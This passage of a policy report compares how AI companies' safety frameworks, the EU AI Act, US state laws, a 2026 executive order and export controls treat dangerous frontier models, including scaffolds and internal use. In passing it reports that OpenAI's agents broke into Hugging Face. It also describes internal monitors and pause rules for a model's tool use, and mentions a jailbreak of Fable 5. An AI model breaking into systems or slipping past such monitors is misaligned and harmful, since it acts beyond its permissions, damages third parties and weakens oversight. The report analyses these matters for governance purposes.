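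### Duties before release

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Whether a safety framework covers this period depends on the type of danger and, at OpenAI, also on the threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Tests must also cover important agents that only staff will use. A model rated Critical needs safeguards throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The narrower Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

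OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of its framework also stated that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still planning the update, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

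OpenAI stopped only part of the work on Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already paused some training for two weeks. In August it also paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements, but continued smaller runs that did. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were the missing Critical standard, but an outsider can't easily judge this because the framework had never described what that standard would contain.

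The new internal controls are nevertheless substantial. Before staff can use an Astra model widely as a coding agent, it has to pass an alignment test and go through a period of restricted use. Automatic monitors watch every internal use of Astra that involves tools. If they raise a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it watches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a public account of its safeguards from November, groups them into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages.

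An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, applied as soon as a model's weights existed. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model if it was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't introduce those safeguards at once, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime.

Version 3.4 has no such condition on storage. Anthropic must instead publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already reported on. Its regular reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model that is dangerous only because it could help make weapons doesn't trigger either duty. Staff can use a powerful model for weeks before the public learns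 of its risks.

Anthropic recommends strict internal controls once AI can automate research. It thinks a company should by then be able to argue that no malicious employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, "up to and including the company’s CEO". Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, and some insiders could alter the model itself. Security against outsiders doesn't reduce this risk, because these insiders already have access to the weights.

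Companies' practices differed even before Astra. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use of a model. The printed replies included testing before such use, testing after it, and running only some of the tests beforehand.

### How much the frameworks bind

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the results by area.

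| Area | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses thresholds as part of analysis, the area with the lowest top score. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the developer would accept. The paper recommends that thresholds include safety margins, and that developers update their protections when scaffolds or attacks improve, even if the model stays the same. It treats protection against theft as a separate category from deployment safeguards.

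The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's 34% is for an older version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. SaferAI had already noted that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic does publish its changes with reasons, so critics can judge whether dropping the sixfold buffer was justified.

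SaferAI's other main complaint is that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI is clearer about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

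Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic goes further by separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway.

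These clauses partly undo the fixed baselines of 2021 and 2023. The baselines still determine whether a model counts as dangerous, but a developer can weaken the protection around a dangerous model when a competitor is careless. This makes some sense for safeguards on use, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when one company refuses. It makes less sense for security, because a thief who steals a second model gets a permanent copy to alter, and that model may be better than the first at something nobody has tested.

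## Whether laws regulate the model, the system or the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own frameworks. Laws are harder to change, so their definitions matter a great deal. The European Union and three American states identify the most dangerous models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Adding a scaffold doesn't change that amount, but some of the laws account for added software in other ways.

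### The European Union's models and systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The duties for a system depend mostly on its purpose. The strictest duties for a model apply if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

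The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it writes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Tools can therefore affect whether the Act's strictest model rules apply, which is not true under any of the American state laws.

The EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce those risks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to do this, and regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But under it, providers' assessments should also cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture,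 other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing power available when it runs.

An appendix on elicitation applies the same idea to testing. Testers should match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, and use scaffolds and tools equivalent to those it is expected to be used with. The code therefore combines the attacker-based view with part of the system view, and makes the model's developer responsible for both. It is less specific about outside testers, who must get "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make that term precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

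A company that modifies somebody else's model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at roughly a third of the computation used for the original training. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than 1% of that computation. Removing a model's refusals can take even less, and adding a scaffold requires no training. Under this threshold, the people most likely to make a finished model dangerous will almost never become its provider.

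### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly the same words. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

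All three laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law firm Cooley points this out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

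California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computation to train the model. This most naturally means that a company fine-tuning a downloaded model does not count the original developer's computation as its own, though a court could decide otherwise. If the original training did count, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning on a large open-weight model would produce a new frontier model.

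None of the three laws counts the computation a model uses when it runs, or the effect of an enhancement on its performance. If an enhancement improves a model as much as five times the training computation would, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. But if the enhancement used only 1% as much computation as the original training, the legal total rises only to 5.05 × 10²⁵, and raising the token budget doesn't change it.

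Distilled models are another gap in these laws. New York's original December 2025 act covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendment removed this provision, along with a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Without the ban, the act mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, as California's does.

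### Duties that attach to a company

Under the state laws, training one large enough model makes a company a frontier developer. Some duties then apply to each model. By the time the company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions.

The heavier duties fall on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a single framework covering all their frontier models. It must explain how they set capability thresholds, test against them, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. The report on each model must also summarise the model's risk assessment. Illinois will require the framework from 2028, along with a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with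 the law, including by following its own framework, rather than whether a particular model is safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that the law should regulate the few large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, rather than models or their uses. A company's total spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply to it, so regulators wouldn't need to measure each model's training.

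The evidence on enhancements supports their position. If distillation, longer running times and better scaffolds can make a model more capable, a threshold based on one model's training will become a worse guide to danger. The list of companies that spend billions on AI will change more slowly. Spending is also easier for an outsider to check than training computation. California's law seems to reflect this problem, since it requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether people outside the company could verify them.

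A model can also be dangerous before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A law that applied only at release would not have covered this, but a duty on the company can. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

One objection to regulating developers is that the rules may stop covering the weights once they leave the company. The state laws' security requirement, for example, covers only unreleased weights. Theft of the weights is a "critical safety incident", which the company must report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a copy of a company's best model, the company would therefore have no duty to report the theft under that heading unless it had already led to death or injury. Whoever holds the copy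 has no duties as a developer unless they do enough training of their own.

Published weights and smaller companies raise the same problem. Under California's SB 53, a developer with an excellent model and $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework. The state's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the frontier in hacking, which suggests that such risks may come soon.

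This objection is strong, but it applies to model-based laws as well, because no definition of a dangerous model enables a government to recall copies from private computers. A developer-based law could, like a model-based one, set conditions that a developer must meet before it publishes weights and require it to report a theft at once. The state laws contain neither a condition on publishing nor a general duty to report stolen weights, and regulating models instead of companies would not fix that weakness.

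### What Washington benchmarked

At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", without using a computation threshold.

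This is the closest any of these governments has come to regulating capability directly, since whether a model qualifies depends on its skill at hacking rather than its size or training cost. But the order covers only one kind of danger. The benchmark is also secret, so outsiders can't tell which scaffolds or token budgets the testers use, and these can determine the result.

Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and reports that the administration finalised it in early August without publishing it.

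### What the export controls covered

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic's two newest models subject to export controls. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that Anthropic get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

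Before the letter became public, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out three things the government might have controlled: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can produce, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of the company's foreign employees and none of its ordinary customers.

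The letter named the models without singling out their weights or particular answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce was treating remote access through Anthropic's service as a "release" of the model. The law firm considers this new because Commerce had not previously controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, and because three Commerce advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 had indicated that remote use of software is not an export. In practice, the government used rules written for transferring technology to control access to a service.

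The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is lawful, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train its own model, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay's counterexample is that people can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the letter on 23 June.

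A failure in the system around the model prompted the letter. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic said that it had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is a dispute about marginal risk, and the letter contained no standard for settling it.

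The partial reversal two weeks later shows that the government was regulating more than a set of weights. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, although it uses the same underlying model and has stronger safeguards. The government released the version with weaker safeguards first because it trusted the people who would use it, which is how someone who assesses systems or attackers would decide. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

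The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted the export of weights from models above a computation threshold, but exempted models whose weights were already public, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

### A new scaffold for a compliant model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, tests it as the law requires and sells access to it. Eight months later, a small firm releases a scaffold that lets the model break into corporate networks it couldn't break into before. The small firm hasn't trained anything, and the weights haven't changed since the company tested them.

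| Rules | The model's developer | The scaffold's maker |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Has to keep assessing the risk, including from foreseeable software | May have duties for an AI system, depending on its purpose |
| The three state laws | Has to report certain serious incidents, but probably not to publish a new report on the model | Has no duties as a frontier developer |
| Executive order of 2 June | Can cooperate voluntarily | Has no duties |
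| Export controls like those of 12 June | Has to cut off anyone who needs a licence and lacks one | Loses access if it is foreign and has no licence |

In the EU, much would depend on whether the scaffold was reasonably foreseeable. A scaffold that runs the model in a loop with a command line certainly was, and a developer that had tested without one would have little excuse. A new technique is harder to judge, but the code describes evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, so the developer could not rely on its original tests once it knew about the scaffold.

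Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. The model's developer has to publish a new report if it releases a substantially modified version, but an outsider's scaffold doesn't modify the model, so it doesn't trigger this requirement. Each large developer writes its own test for what counts as a substantial modification.

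If the scaffold then causes a disaster, the developer may have to report it, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The harm must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The laws exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. In this example the model supplied the reasoning, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

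These definitions might also exempt a developer when criminals use its model for hacking, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang supervises and corrects the agent, even a billion-dollar attack might not qualify. A human-directed attack with a biological weapon would qualify, because expert-level help with such weapons counts whether or not anyone supervises the model.

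If the scaffold were built around a small model instead, the state laws might not apply at all, because they don't count a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, however good the software around it is. The EU could still designate such a model on grounds other than training compute. AISLE's scanner found real flaws with a very cheap model.

The executive order provides for tests before release and does not mention scaffolds added later, although it directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Export controls could stop the misuse quickly, but in June they also stopped everybody else's work. The developer has a better remedy because it can block the scaffold from its service without waiting for a government.

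None of this helps much if the company has published the weights, because the developer can't block the scaffold and nobody can carry out an order to cut off access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observes that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that Chinese companies released two capable coding models for anyone to download in the same period as the ban on Anthropic's. For published weights, these rules could make a difference only during testing before release, and the EU's code is the only one that calls for the developer to include other people's software in those tests.
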